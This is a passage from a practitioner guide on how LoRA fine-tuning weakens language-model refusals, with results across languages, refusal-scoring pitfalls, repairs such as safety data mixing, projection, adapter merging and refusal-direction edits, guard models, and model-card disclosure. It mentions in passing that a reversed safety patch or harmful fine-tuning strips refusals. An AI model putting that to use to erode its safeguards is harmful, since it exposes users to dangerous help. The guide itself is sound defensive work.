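Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Fine-tuning on mathematics had little effect on refusals in any model, while fine-tuning on general requests greatly reduced them in every model. Fine-tuning on code had almost no effect on Qwen but left the smaller Llama refusing only 13.6% of harmful requests. Each figure comes from one seed, so chance may explain a change of two or three points but cannot explain a fall of 64.5 points.

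Paramkusham found much less drift. Of the study's 216 runs, 54 used ordinary QLoRA on medical, legal or financial data, and the other 162 tested ways of protecting refusals. In the 36 ordinary runs with Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, the share of harmful requests the models did not refuse rose by an average of 3.3 points. The largest rise was Gemma's after medical training, from 1.5% to 11.8%. The average excludes the third model, TinyLlama, because it had refused none of the 200 harmful requests before training. Adding misleading statements to the training data made no consistent difference.

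Averaged over seeds, harmful compliance rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and data. This is weaker evidence of a small general effect than it appears, because all six results for each model are compared with the same measurement of the starting model. If that measurement happened to be a little low, all six would seem to show a rise.

Released medical models are not consistently safer or less safe than general models. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 of them with general models from the same families. Seven of the medical models broke the rules less often than their general counterparts. The average difference was 3.4 points in favour of the medical models, which could easily be due to chance. UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe with four billion weights but safer with 27 billion.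 Many of the pairs used Llama models, and every Llama model in the study broke the rules on more than 60% of the instructions, so fine-tuning had limited room to make them worse.

The broadest study, *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026), covers 100 models, including medical and legal ones already in wide use. It found large changes, and models often improved on some safety tests while getting worse on others. Seth and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement between tests in a single model. After medical training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the requests in one collection, HarmBench, and 22.1% of those in another, AdvBench. An organisation that used only one of these collections would reach opposite conclusions depending on which it chose.

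### Why the studies disagree

The length of the training answers probably explains part of the gap between the medical results. Paramkusham's medical questions called for short answers, such as an exam option or a yes or no. Seth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and its refusals on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Paramkusham used the same collection with Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusals fell only from 91.5% to 86.7%. Training on long, helpful replies to patients may make a model more compliant than training on short answers, although the two studies also differed in model size and in how they scored refusals. The medical conversations hardly changed the model's exam score, which fell from 52.5% to 50.6%, so an exam would have given no useful warning of the drop in refusals.

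Fraser and colleagues tested whether the increase in harmful compliance after training on Dolly and Alpaca came from the answers in those datasets or from the training process itself. They had Llama write its own answers to the same questions, then trained it on those. Its rate of harmful compliance ended up much lower than after training on the original answers, and only slightly above the starting model's. The training process was the same in both cases, so most of the increase must have come from the original answers.

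Even the same dataset does not always produce drift. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) found that three models stayed close to their original behaviour after training on a cleaned version of Alpaca. The result comes from one seed and a different version of the data, so it does not overturn the earlier findings, but it is a reason to test for damage rather than assume it.

The effect of longer training is also unsettled. Fraser and colleagues found that harmful compliance rose or stayed high with each further pass through the training data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it rose during the first two passes and then tended to fall, so two eight-billion-weight models finished about where they had started. Only the one-billion-weight Llama became more harmful on average. An organisation that changes the number of passes after a safety test therefore has to repeat the test.

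### LoRA compared with other small add-ons

Taraghi and colleagues compared LoRA with three other methods that leave the original weights unchanged. IA3 trains numbers that scale some of the model's internal signals up or down. Prompt tuning and P-tuning train artificial tokens that the software adds to each request. The team used these methods to train 235 versions of four models, each with seven or eight billion weights, on general conversations. They trained 96 more versions on code. They tested the adapted models on 11 kinds of hazard and on questions that probe for nine kinds of social bias.

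LoRA and IA3 were generally safer and disturbed fairness less than the two prompt-based methods, which more often worsened both safety and fairness. These results give a team that already plans to use LoRA no safety reason to switch. Versions trained on code were about as safe as comparable versions trained on conversations, so the training task mattered less than in Seth and colleagues' study.

The starting model mattered a good deal. Llama 3 8B was fairly stable, Qwen 2.5 improved slightly, Mistral varied most, and Gemma 7B lost the most safety. But model family is a poor predictor of how safety will change. A Gemma model of the same size still refused harmful requests in Qi and colleagues' experiments, and newer Llama models lost more safety than Gemma in Seth and colleagues' tests.

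Safety and fairness need separate scores because versions that became safer did not reliably become fairer. Taraghi and colleagues also found that average scores hid declines in particular categories, such as requests about child abuse or bias about nationality. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) reports changes that no refusal test would detect. Training on code selected by ordinary methods increased a model's reliance on stereotypes, and training on medical questions lowered its score on a test of truthfulness. A school or public agency whose model writes about people should include a bias test, regardless of the model's refusal results.

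### Testing in every language

Many public-interest projects work in several languages, and a test in English can miss most of the drift in safety behaviour. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated 1,000 harmless examples from English into eight other languages. They trained six small models on each version, with three seeds and two lengths of training. They then tested 357 models, including the originals and some extra runs, on SORRY-Bench in English and in the language of each model's training data. The results below are for the smallest models after one pass through the training data.

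| Starting model | Training language | Compliance in English, before | After | Compliance in training language, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% | 65.5% | | |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% | 38.4% | | |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
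| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% | 69.8% | | |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

Training Llama on Hindi made it comply with more harmful requests in English and fewer in Hindi, so testing in only one language would have missed the opposite change in the other. The compliance of a larger model, Gemma 3 4B, hardly changed when it was both trained and tested in English. After training on Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Changes in general ability did not predict these results.

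Qwen's falling rates may be a sign of damage rather than improvement, since the model also became less willing to answer harmless requests. The training settings also affected the size of the drift. Hawkins and colleagues multiplied LoRA's added matrices by 8 in their main runs. With a multiplier of 2, as in Paramkusham's recipe, Portuguese training raised Gemma's compliance in English to 36.8%, compared with 72.0% in the main runs.

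Drift can also appear in a language that was not in the training data. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) trained Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 600 harmless instructions in each of English, Korean and Chinese. They published their main predictions in advance and used three seeds. They scored the model's answers to 291 harmful requests with a guard model, a separate classifier that screens a language model's answers. The share of answers flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9% in Korean, with no detectable change in English.

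Some of the Korean training examples were poor, so the researchers trained again without any Korean. The guard still flagged just over 18% of the Korean answers. It also flagged 11.7 percentage points more of the answers in Thai, which had never been in the training data. A helpline that fine-tunes only on English messages therefore still has to test every language it accepts.

### Mistakes in scoring

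A trivial error can make an automatic score badly wrong. Paramkusham counted an answer as a refusal if its opening contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry, but". The program looked for a straight apostrophe, but Llama 3.2 1B wrote curly ones after some kinds of training. The first version of the study therefore reported that legal training had raised the model's harmful compliance to 70.2%. Once the program treated both apostrophes alike, the rate for the same answers was 10.2%, compared with 8.5% before training, so almost all of the apparent increase came from refusals miscounted as compliance.

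A second weakness of phrase-matching is that it counts every answer without a listed phrase as compliance, including gibberish. Using a guard model does not necessarily solve this. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice science questions until it answered nearly everything with a single letter. Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, marked many of these one-letter replies to harmful requests as unsafe, although a single letter gives no help with such a request. Models that gave more incoherent answers also appeared more harmful.

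Refusal and harm also need to be measured separately. A model can answer a question about revenge on a neighbour by suggesting mediation, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the same models for both, the two measures did not move together. In Nikkumbh and colleagues' English tests, refusals fell by 5.3 points while the share of flagged answers hardly changed. A report that gives only one of these figures should specify which.

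A guard model may also flag more answers simply because the model's writing style has changed. In Nikkumbh and colleagues' study, the share of Korean answers to harmless requests that the guard flagged rose by 5.5 percentage points after fine-tuning. If the same effect added 5.5 points for harmful requests, the real rise in harmful Korean answers would be 7.2 points rather than 12.7.

The team checked this with readers who did not know which model had written each answer. One of the researchers read first and found no significant rise. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then found significant rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with the guard's 14.1 on the same version of the model. So the drift was real, but smaller than the guard had measured. Switching to another guard might not have helped, since the three alternatives the team tried agreed with the team's Korean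 labels on only 18 to 22 of 30 answers, compared with 24 for the original.

### Reading the answers

A small organisation can copy this check by mixing the answers from both models, hiding which model produced each one, and asking two fluent readers to label each answer as refusal, safe help, harmful help or nonsense. These labels separate outcomes that automatic scores tend to confuse. The team can settle disagreements between the readers as it did for the test set.

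If there are too many answers to read, the team can start with the requests on which the automatic score changed between the two models. One of Nikkumbh and colleagues' readers marked 17 more answers unsafe after fine-tuning, and a net 16 of these came from the 53 requests, out of 225, on which the automatic score had changed. The team should still read a random sample of the rest, in case the guard misses the same kind of harm in both models. It should also read every answer about risks specific to the service, because general-purpose guards may not detect a breach of lending law or a dangerous delay in sending a mother to hospital.

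## Keeping and repairing safety behaviour

If fine-tuning makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, an organisation can change the training data, change the training run, edit the finished weights or add protections around the running model. The options depend on what the organisation controls. A team that did its own fine-tuning can use all four. A charity that downloaded someone else's medical model cannot change the data or the training, and a customer of a hosting service may only be able to add protections around the model.

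| What the organisation controls | Main remedies | What they need | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adding refusals | A few hundred checked examples | Days of staff work |
| Training run | Limits on changes to the weights or answers | The starting model, the data and special training software | Hours |
| Finished weights | Adding back a safety difference, merging, patches | The starting model and usually a safer reference model | Seconds or minutes, plus testing |
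| Running system | Guard models, narrow scope, human review | Software and staff | Continuous |

Seth and colleagues' SafeTune library includes many of the methods that change the training run or the weights. Its licence allows free use for research, education and auditing but not commercial use, so a charity that charges for its service should check the terms.

### Adding refusals to the data

The simplest remedy is to mix refusals into the training data, which ordinary training software can use without changes.

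*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested adding safety examples to the training data of models fine-tuned on medicine, then law, then code, with 5,000 examples of each. Its safety score is the average of a refusal rate, a truthfulness score and a score for avoiding bias. Llama 2's score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 after ordinary training, but only to 64.8 when safety examples made up 10% of the data at each stage, so the examples prevented a little under half of the loss. The average score on the three new tasks was 60.9 with the safety examples and 62.7 without them.

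Refusals can also help when the training data contains harmful answers. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025), adding safety examples to such data cut the average harmful score across three models from 19.0 to 7.5. Task accuracy rose slightly, from 52.7% to 53.8%.

A helpdesk with 3,000 training examples could start with about 300 refusals. Writing or checking them would cost about $450, at three minutes each and $30 an hour. The starting model can draft the refusals before fine-tuning, which keeps their wording close to what it already produces, and staff can correct them. The helpdesk should also budget for the matching harmless requests.

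### Safety data that made models less safe

A dataset described as safe may contain few refusals. Paramkusham mixed medical, legal and financial data with preferred answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of people's choices between two answers to the same request. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised harmful compliance in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 by an average of 9.6 percentage points. In the worst case, Gemma trained on medical data, it rose from 11.8% to 56.5%.

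Most of the preferred answers were helpful replies to ordinary requests, so the "safety" data mainly trained the models to help. Paramkusham also trained LoRA adapters on these answers alone, with no medical, legal or financial data. Gemma's harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 24.5% and Llama's from 8.5% to 10.5%. Only TinyLlama's fell, from 100% to 88%.

Some of the 9.6-point rise may have had other causes. The legal and financial runs with safety data used more than four times as many examples from those fields as the ordinary runs. The medical runs used the same 9,502 medical examples, but the added data and smaller batches increased the number of updates from 891 to about 2,550. Results also varied widely with the random seed. Three Gemma models trained on financial data in otherwise identical runs complied with 2%, 15% and 69.5% of harmful requests.

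Before using a public safety collection, an organisation can read 100 answers at random and count the refusals. If only ten are refusals, training on 300 examples from the collection adds about 30 refusals and 270 more examples of helpful answers.

### Leaving the safety prompt out of training

A safety prompt is an instruction that software adds to every request, such as "Decline requests that could help someone hurt another person". Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers leave this prompt out during fine-tuning and include it once the model is in use. If thousands of training examples pair the prompt with helpful answers, the model may learn to help whenever it sees the prompt. Leaving it out of training may preserve more of its original effect.

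This seems to conflict with the advice to use the same instructions in training and in service. A team can follow both by keeping the task instructions identical and leaving only the safety paragraph out of training. Comparing the two versions takes one extra training run. The comparison should include harmless requests, because a reminder to behave responsibly made the smaller MedGemma refuse almost every harmless hospital instruction.

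### Limiting what training can change

An organisation can also add a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{change}}$$

The first term measures errors on the new task, and the second measures unwanted changes from the starting model. A larger λ protects the old behaviour more strongly but limits how much the model can learn. The penalty that protected the opening words of Llama 2's answers was of this kind. *SafeAnchor* includes a penalty on changes to the model's token probabilities across 500 safety examples.

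*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) instead identifies the patterns of internal activity that accompany refusals in the starting model, and penalises changes to them during training. After training on ten deliberately harmful examples, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 70.5% of the requests in one test under ordinary LoRA and 0.85% under RefusalGuard. However, its accuracy on a test of school mathematics was 67% with RefusalGuard and 76% with ordinary LoRA. Gemma 2 9B lost about ten points. A team with harmless data faces a smaller threat, and might reasonably decide that the added protection does not justify this loss of accuracy.

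Projection removes part of an update instead of penalising it. If v is a direction in the weights that affects safety, with length 1, and g is the proposed update, the corrected update is

$$g' = g - (v \cdot g)\,v$$

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and g is (5, 0). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives v · g = 3, so the software subtracts 3v, or (1.8, 2.4), from g. This leaves (3.2, −2.4). The new update no longer moves along v, but its length has fallen from 5 to 4, so the model may learn the task more slowly.

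SafeAnchor removes several safety-related directions from the training update at once. SafeGrad compares the update for the new task with one calculated from safety examples, and removes only the part of the task update that works against safety. Safe LoRA is applied after training. It finds directions linked to safety from the difference between a safety-trained model and its pretrained version, and keeps the part of the LoRA update that lies along them.

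Ponkshe and colleagues found in experiments that the main directions of safety training also strengthened learning from harmful answers, so keeping an update within those directions does not guarantee that it is safe. This is a reason for caution about all these methods, especially Safe LoRA. The methods may still work in practice, but each needs testing on the model in question.

### When one adaptation follows another

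Guo, Wu and Yiu ran their three-stage comparison with five seeds. The results for Llama 2 after medicine, law and code were as follows.

| Method | Safety score | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Vaccine, before fine-tuning | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 |
| 10% safety examples | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

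Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern, with its score falling from 88.7 to 39.2 with ordinary LoRA and to 82.6 with SafeAnchor. Simply adding safety examples came close to SafeGrad in both models and did slightly better on the new tasks.

SafeAnchor combines projection, the penalty on changed probabilities and a test after each stage. If the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5% of its original value, the software trains briefly on safety examples. It did so only three times in 15 adaptations, so projection and the penalty probably preserved most of the safety behaviour. The three-stage run took under eight hours on two A100s, which would cost about $8 at the marketplace price used earlier, though the staff time to set up the software would cost much more.

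The safety scores should be treated cautiously, because Llama 2 could average 91.4 only by scoring at least 74 on the truthfulness test, even if it scored 100 on the other two parts. Paramkusham's best starting model scored 53 on a multiple-choice version of that test. The difference between methods may still be real, but the 91.4 average should not be read as a refusal rate.

A helpline that updates its model every few months can avoid some of this accumulated loss by going back to the original model each time and training once on all its current examples. This costs little for a few thousand examples and lets the helpline remove old ones that no longer apply. Guo, Wu and Yiu's comparison does not include this option.

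### Two conflicting results for Vaccine

Seth and colleagues report that when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on legal data, its refusal rate was 93.6% with a method they call "SafeGrad/Vaccine" and 51.9% without it. On code, the rates were 95.0% and 51.1%. But *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that a model trained on medical data with Vaccine complied with 99% of harmful requests, compared with 14% after ordinary fine-tuning. On financial data, the figures were 94% and 81%.

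The two papers probably did not test the same method. SafeGrad and Vaccine come from different papers and work differently. Seth and colleagues describe them separately in one part of their paper and group them under one label in another, but the table with the strong results names only SafeGrad, so those results are weak evidence for Vaccine.

*Vaccine* (2024) was also designed for a different stage, the developer's safety training. It adds small disturbances to the model's internal signals during that training so that refusals are harder to disrupt later. The ICML paper seems to have applied the disturbances during the medical and financial fine-tuning instead. According to that paper, the method failed because the disturbances follow the errors on the new task. If the data contains no harmful examples, they can push the model towards harmful behaviour instead of preparing it to resist.

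Guo, Wu and Yiu found that applying Vaccine once, before fine-tuning on harmless data, helped. This fits the view that timing matters, although the models and tests also differed. *Antibody* (2026) notes that a defence used before fine-tuning has to be applied only once, but may not withstand high learning rates or long training.

A small team has little reason to choose Vaccine, which has a mixed record even against the harmful data it was designed for. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, it lowered the average harmful score from 19.0 to 12.8, but task accuracy fell from 52.7% to 46.4%. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), which describes a different method from *SafeAnchor*, it lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's harmful score only slightly, from 68.95 to 62.8.

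SafeGrad looks more promising, but Seth and colleagues tested it with one seed, and its refusal rates exceeded the original model's 80.3%. Some of the extra refusals could be of harmless requests, which their main comparison does not count. Seven other training methods they tested barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and did not carry over between model families. With the ICML paper's own method, harmful compliance was between 2% and 4% after training on code, finance or medicine, compared with 4.5% before, and the coding score improved. Other teams should replicate that result before a clinic relies on it.

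### Adding a safety difference to finished weights

An organisation that cannot repeat the training may still be able to repair the weights. Task arithmetic uses the simple form of merging described earlier. The organisation gives a copy of the starting model extra safety training, then adds a fraction of the resulting weight changes to the fine-tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{safer}} - \theta_{\text{start}})$$

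If the extra safety training raised a weight by 0.05 and α is 0.2, the repair raises the same weight in the fine-tuned model by 0.01. The calculation takes seconds, but someone must first train the safer reference model. Seth and colleagues trained theirs on HH-RLHF, the dataset that caused problems for Paramkusham. They used both answers in each pair, so training could also make the rejected answers less likely. This may explain why the reference was more useful.

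RESTA uses the same idea. Layer-by-layer merging, as in SafeMERGE, checks each layer and restores only those whose changes seem to conflict with safety. Seth and colleagues tried all three methods on the clinical assistant they had made by training Llama 3.2 3B on conversations between patients and doctors.

| Version | Refusals on HarmBench | Refusals on AdvBench | Medical exam | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
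| Starting model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | |
| Task arithmetic, α = 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 seconds |
| RESTA, strength 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 seconds |
| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 seconds |

SafeMERGE recovered about half of the lost refusals on HarmBench and kept the exam score. When asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a cabinet without leaving a record, the fine-tuned assistant had repeated a stock sentence about regulations, whereas the repaired model clearly refused. The repaired model did not improve on every request the team tried, and it still failed to refuse 28% of HarmBench requests.

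When the team added the safety difference at full strength, refusals fell to 13.5% and the exam score fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Adding more of the safety difference can therefore make a model less safe as well as less capable. A team should try several small values of α, choose one using a set of development requests, and test the chosen version on different requests.

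Seth and colleagues also tried unlearning, which trains the finished model against a list of unwanted answers. It raised the refusal rate of the badly damaged Llama 3.2 3B coding model from 13.6% to 99.1%, compared with 68% for task arithmetic. Unlearning needs examples of the harmful material and another training run. It is also essential to test the model on harmless requests, because a refusal rate so close to 100% may mean that it refuses those too.

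### Merging two LoRA adapters correctly

A team can store the safety training as a LoRA adapter and merge it with the adapter for its own task. Leaving aside the fixed scaling factor α/r, the task adapter changes a weight matrix by B₁A₁ and the safety adapter by B₂A₂. If the team wants to add the safety update with weight λ, the right result is

$$\Delta W = B_1A_1 + \lambda B_2A_2$$

The algebra shows why adding the B matrices and the A matrices separately, the mistake described earlier, goes wrong:

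$$(B_1+\lambda B_2)(A_1+\lambda A_2) = B_1A_1 + \lambda B_1A_2 + \lambda B_2A_1 + \lambda^2B_2A_2$$

The two middle terms each multiply a factor from one adapter by a factor from the other, and neither training run produced them. The safety update also has the wrong weight, which is 0.25 instead of 0.5 when λ = 0.5. In the earlier single-number example, the four terms are 6, 5, 6 and 5, which add up to 22 instead of the correct 16.

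Placing the matrices side by side avoids both errors:

$$\begin{bmatrix}B_1 & \lambda B_2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}A_1\\A_2\end{bmatrix} = B_1A_1 + \lambda B_2A_2$$

If the adapters have different scaling factors, the software first multiplies each B by its adapter's factor. If only one adapter covers a layer, the software fills the other's place with zeros.

Paramkusham's first merge added the matrices separately and dropped the safety adapter's feed-forward layers. It raised harmful compliance in Gemma and Llama by an average of 9.1 points compared with the fine-tuned models before merging. The corrected merge raised it by only 1.3 points, but lowered Gemma's truthfulness score by 3.8 points. Correcting the merge removed most of the damage but did not make the models safer, probably because the safety adapter was trained on the same helpful replies.

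### Two repairs based on a refusal direction

Two new methods restore refusals without training a safer model. Each finds a refusal direction by comparing the starting model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The method then edits the fine-tuned model's weights to strengthen any signal along that direction.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, call their method SPECTRA. For a weight matrix W, it calculates

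$$W' = W + \alpha\,r r^{\top}\Pi W$$

where r is the refusal direction and Π keeps only the part of the layer's output that is most active on harmful requests. If the filtered output has a refusal signal of 4 and α is 0.1, the edit adds 0.4 in the refusal direction. A harmless request should produce little of this signal, so the edit should hardly affect it.

The team repaired five public models and tested each on harmful requests from its own field. They also counted how many more of 1,000 ordinary requests each model refused after the repair than before.

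| Fine-tuned model | Harmful compliance, before | After SPECTRA | Extra false refusals, SPECTRA | Extra false refusals, SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% | 0.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | −0.8 points | 19.1 points |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% | 7.0% | 0.1 points | 13.7 points |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% | 5.4% | 0.3 points | 11.2 points |
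| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% | 1.3 points | 16.4 points |

Llama's finance model improved by only two answers on the 142-request finance test, but the other gains were substantial. Both medical models kept their exam scores, and the other specialist scores changed by a few points at most. Gemma's finance model lost five points on a general test of yes-or-no questions.

SafeMERGE's false refusals are a reason for caution about the clinical result above, which seemed to have almost no drawbacks. Seth and colleagues' clinical table covers harmful requests and exam questions, but not harmless requests that a repaired model might decline. Chhabra and colleagues were comparing SafeMERGE with their own method, SPECTRA, so the true difference may be smaller. They also tuned SPECTRA for each model, and the models are from 2023 and 2024, so an organisation with a newer model would have to find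 its own settings.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) uses a similar edit without the filter Π and stores it as a small LoRA-style file that fits any fine-tuned version of the same starting model. Calculating the direction takes one to two minutes on an older data-centre chip, and an organisation can remove the edit by unloading the file.

Safety Direction Adapter, a patch tested on eight relatives of Llama 3.2 1B, raised the average safety score by 8.5 points, compared with 5.9 for RESTA. But it lowered the score for answering harmless requests by 2.1 points, while RESTA raised it by 1.6. Across safety, cyber misuse, false refusals and general ability, both methods gained 2.3 points on average. Three of the eight models became worse overall with Safety Direction Adapter. On models with 27 billion weights, it raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered the score for answering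 harmless requests by 7.6.

The patch's effect also depends on which harmless requests are used to calculate the direction. For one model that the patch had made worse, replacing those requests with ordinary Alpaca requests turned an overall loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5. A helpline could therefore include its own routine messages in the calculation.

Han and Takahashi's scores are uncertain because the three models that judged every answer all agreed on only 22.4% of them. Relying on a single judge could sometimes turn a measured gain in safety into a loss. The average across the eight models is also a poor estimate of the effect on a typical health model, because the eight included the original pretrained model and one deliberately altered to remove refusals. Applying the patch with its sign reversed can weaken refusals, so the team advises controlling access to it.

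### Protections around the running model

Steering adds a refusal direction to the model's internal activity while it writes, without changing the weights. It can easily make a model refuse too often. In Chhabra and colleagues' comparison, one simple form raised false refusals by an average of 94 points. Han and Takahashi found that another, SafetyLock, improved safety by 5.8 points but lowered the score for answering harmless requests by 13.8. Seth and colleagues badly damaged their loan model's performance by steering its later layers, then got better results by steering its early layers more gently.

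A guard model is a more practical choice for most organisations because it works with any language model. One copy can check the incoming message and another can check the draft answer, since a harmless question can still produce a dangerous reply. Llama Guard scored 92.1% on a combined measure of precision and recall in Guo, Wu and Yiu's test of 200 harmful requests. That is encouraging for plain requests in English, but guards have been much less reliable in Korean and on unusual answer formats.

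Services that use a guard model need a plan for handling false alarms. Suppose a helpline receives 15,000 messages a day, 15 of them harmful, and its guard model catches 90% of those while flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag about 163 messages, only 13 or 14 of them harmful. Blocking every flagged message would block about 150 harmless ones. Having staff review them all would take nearly three hours a day at one minute per message. Messages about suicide or violence at home should go to a person in any case.

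Guard models are usually fine-tuned language models. If a helpline trains its guard further on harmless local messages, the guard could become worse at recognising harm, for the same reasons that an assistant can lose its refusals. The helpline should keep the original guard, run both versions on the same harmful and harmless messages, and use the new one only if it misses no more harm than the original. It should also not test its assistant with the guard it uses in service, because the test would miss any harm that the guard fails to recognise.

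Narrowing what the system can do gives more dependable protection. An organisation can limit a sorting model to fixed labels, have an appointment assistant choose from approved replies, and give a model that drafts letters access to only the patient records it needs. A damaged model may still give an unsuitable reply, but these limits leave it fewer ways to cause harm.

Human review works best when the system sends staff a manageable number of difficult cases. Jacaranda's nurses receive possible emergencies directly instead of approving 15,000 replies a day. Reviewers also need the original message and enough time to question the draft, because the Nigerian health workers in Abaluck and colleagues' study were barely better than chance at telling which advice improved their plans.

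### An order of work for a small team

1. Restrict the model's job and access as far as the service allows. Use fixed labels or approved replies where they are enough.
2. Put refusals at about 10% of the training data, with similar harmless requests beside them. Read the examples instead of trusting the dataset's name.
3. Train a LoRA adapter with a moderate learning rate, save several versions and compare each with the starting model.
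4. If refusals have fallen, add examples of the failures and train again from the starting model. Keep separate requests for the final test.
5. If retraining is impossible or does not help, try a weak repair of the weights at several strengths. Reject any version that damages the task or refuses too many harmless requests.
6. Add a guard model and a route to staff, then test the complete system in every language it will use.

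The first step needs little experimental support because the software itself enforces the limits. The case for adding refusals is fairly good, since the benefit appears in several models and the method requires few resources, but 10% is only a starting point because nobody has established the best share for a small helpdesk.

There is less evidence for repairing weights. Results depend heavily on the model and the strength of the edit, the newest methods have not been independently tested, and the main studies used requests in English. A team working in Hausa or Acholi cannot assume that a repair will work in that language. It is also uncertain whether leaving the safety prompt out of training helps, although a team can easily compare training with and without it. If none of these measures restores acceptable behaviour, the team can use the starting model with a better prompt or retrieval,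 and keep the fine-tuned model for work where only staff see its answers.

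## Releasing and maintaining the adapted model

An organisation can keep its finished model in-house, offer it as a service, or publish it for anyone to download. Only publication cannot be reversed, so it makes sense to run the model internally first and publish it later, if at all.

### Release options

| Option | Privacy | Reuse by others | Correcting a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Messages and training data stay in-house | None | The organisation replaces the model |
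| Service | Users send their messages to the organisation, which can hide the model's token probabilities | Others can use the model but not change it | The organisation corrects it for everyone at once |
| LoRA adapter | Users' messages stay with them, but anyone can probe the model for its training data | Anyone with the same starting model can use and change it | The organisation can publish a new version, but each user decides whether to install it |
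| Full weights | The same | Anyone can use and change it | The same |

A LoRA adapter is a much smaller file than a full model and easier to share, but it offers no extra privacy. Anyone can load it onto the starting model and search the result for personal details from the training data. The adapter also needs the exact version of the starting model that the organisation used in training. If the maker takes that version offline, anyone without a copy cannot use the adapter.

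A clinic that trained on patients' messages should normally keep its model in-house. A language organisation that wants schools and developers to build on its work has more reason to publish. It can ask people for an email address before they download the model so that it can warn them of any faults it finds, but a warning does not oblige them to install a corrected version.

### What to write in the model card

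Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model needs to know what it is for, how the organisation made it and how it behaves. A useful model card gives:

- the exact starting model, its version and its licence
- the intended task, users and languages, and uses the organisation advises against
- the source and size of the training data, what contributors agreed to, and which examples another model wrote
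- the training method and settings, the chat template and any standing instructions
- task results for the fine-tuned model and the alternatives, on the same cases
- safety results before and after fine-tuning
- known failures, a version number, a date and a contact address.

Safety results are most useful as counts, because readers can then judge how much could be chance. The figures below are invented.

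| | Starting model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Helped with harmful requests, English | 12 of 300 | 19 of 300 |
| Helped with harmful requests, Hausa | 31 of 300 | 58 of 300 |
| Refused harmless requests, English | 9 of 200 | 6 of 200 |
| Refused harmless requests, Hausa | 22 of 200 | 11 of 200 |

The card should also state who or what scored the answers and whether a guard model was running. A school that plans to use the model in Hausa would learn from this table that it needs a filter, but an average over both languages would hide that need.

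### What published model cards disclose

Few published model cards contain this much. As background to their safety patch, Han and Takahashi used a January 2026 snapshot of Hugging Face to collect models that others had derived from four small starting models. They kept the cards that contained words about fine-tuning or safety, then had a Llama model judge whether each card stated the task, method, training data and anything about safety. They did the same for models derived from Llama 3.1 8B.

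| | Four starting models of 1 to 2 billion weights | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Derived models found | 2,688 | 3,353 |
| Cards kept for scoring | 1,298 | 2,322 |
| State the task | 82% | 81% |
| State the method | 82% | 90% |
| Name the training data | 28% | 35% |
| Mention safety | 11% | 14% |
| Do all four | 5% | 9% |

The percentages are shares of the cards kept for scoring, so they overstate how common it is for cards in the whole collection to mention safety. The discarded cards had none of the safety keywords. If none of them discussed safety in other words, only 147 of the 2,688 small models, or about 5%, had a card that mentioned it. The share with cards that report on the model's refusals is lower still, because a card also counted if it said the model's maker had deliberately removed refusals. The judge was a small model and will have made some mistakes, but probably not enough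 to change the overall finding.

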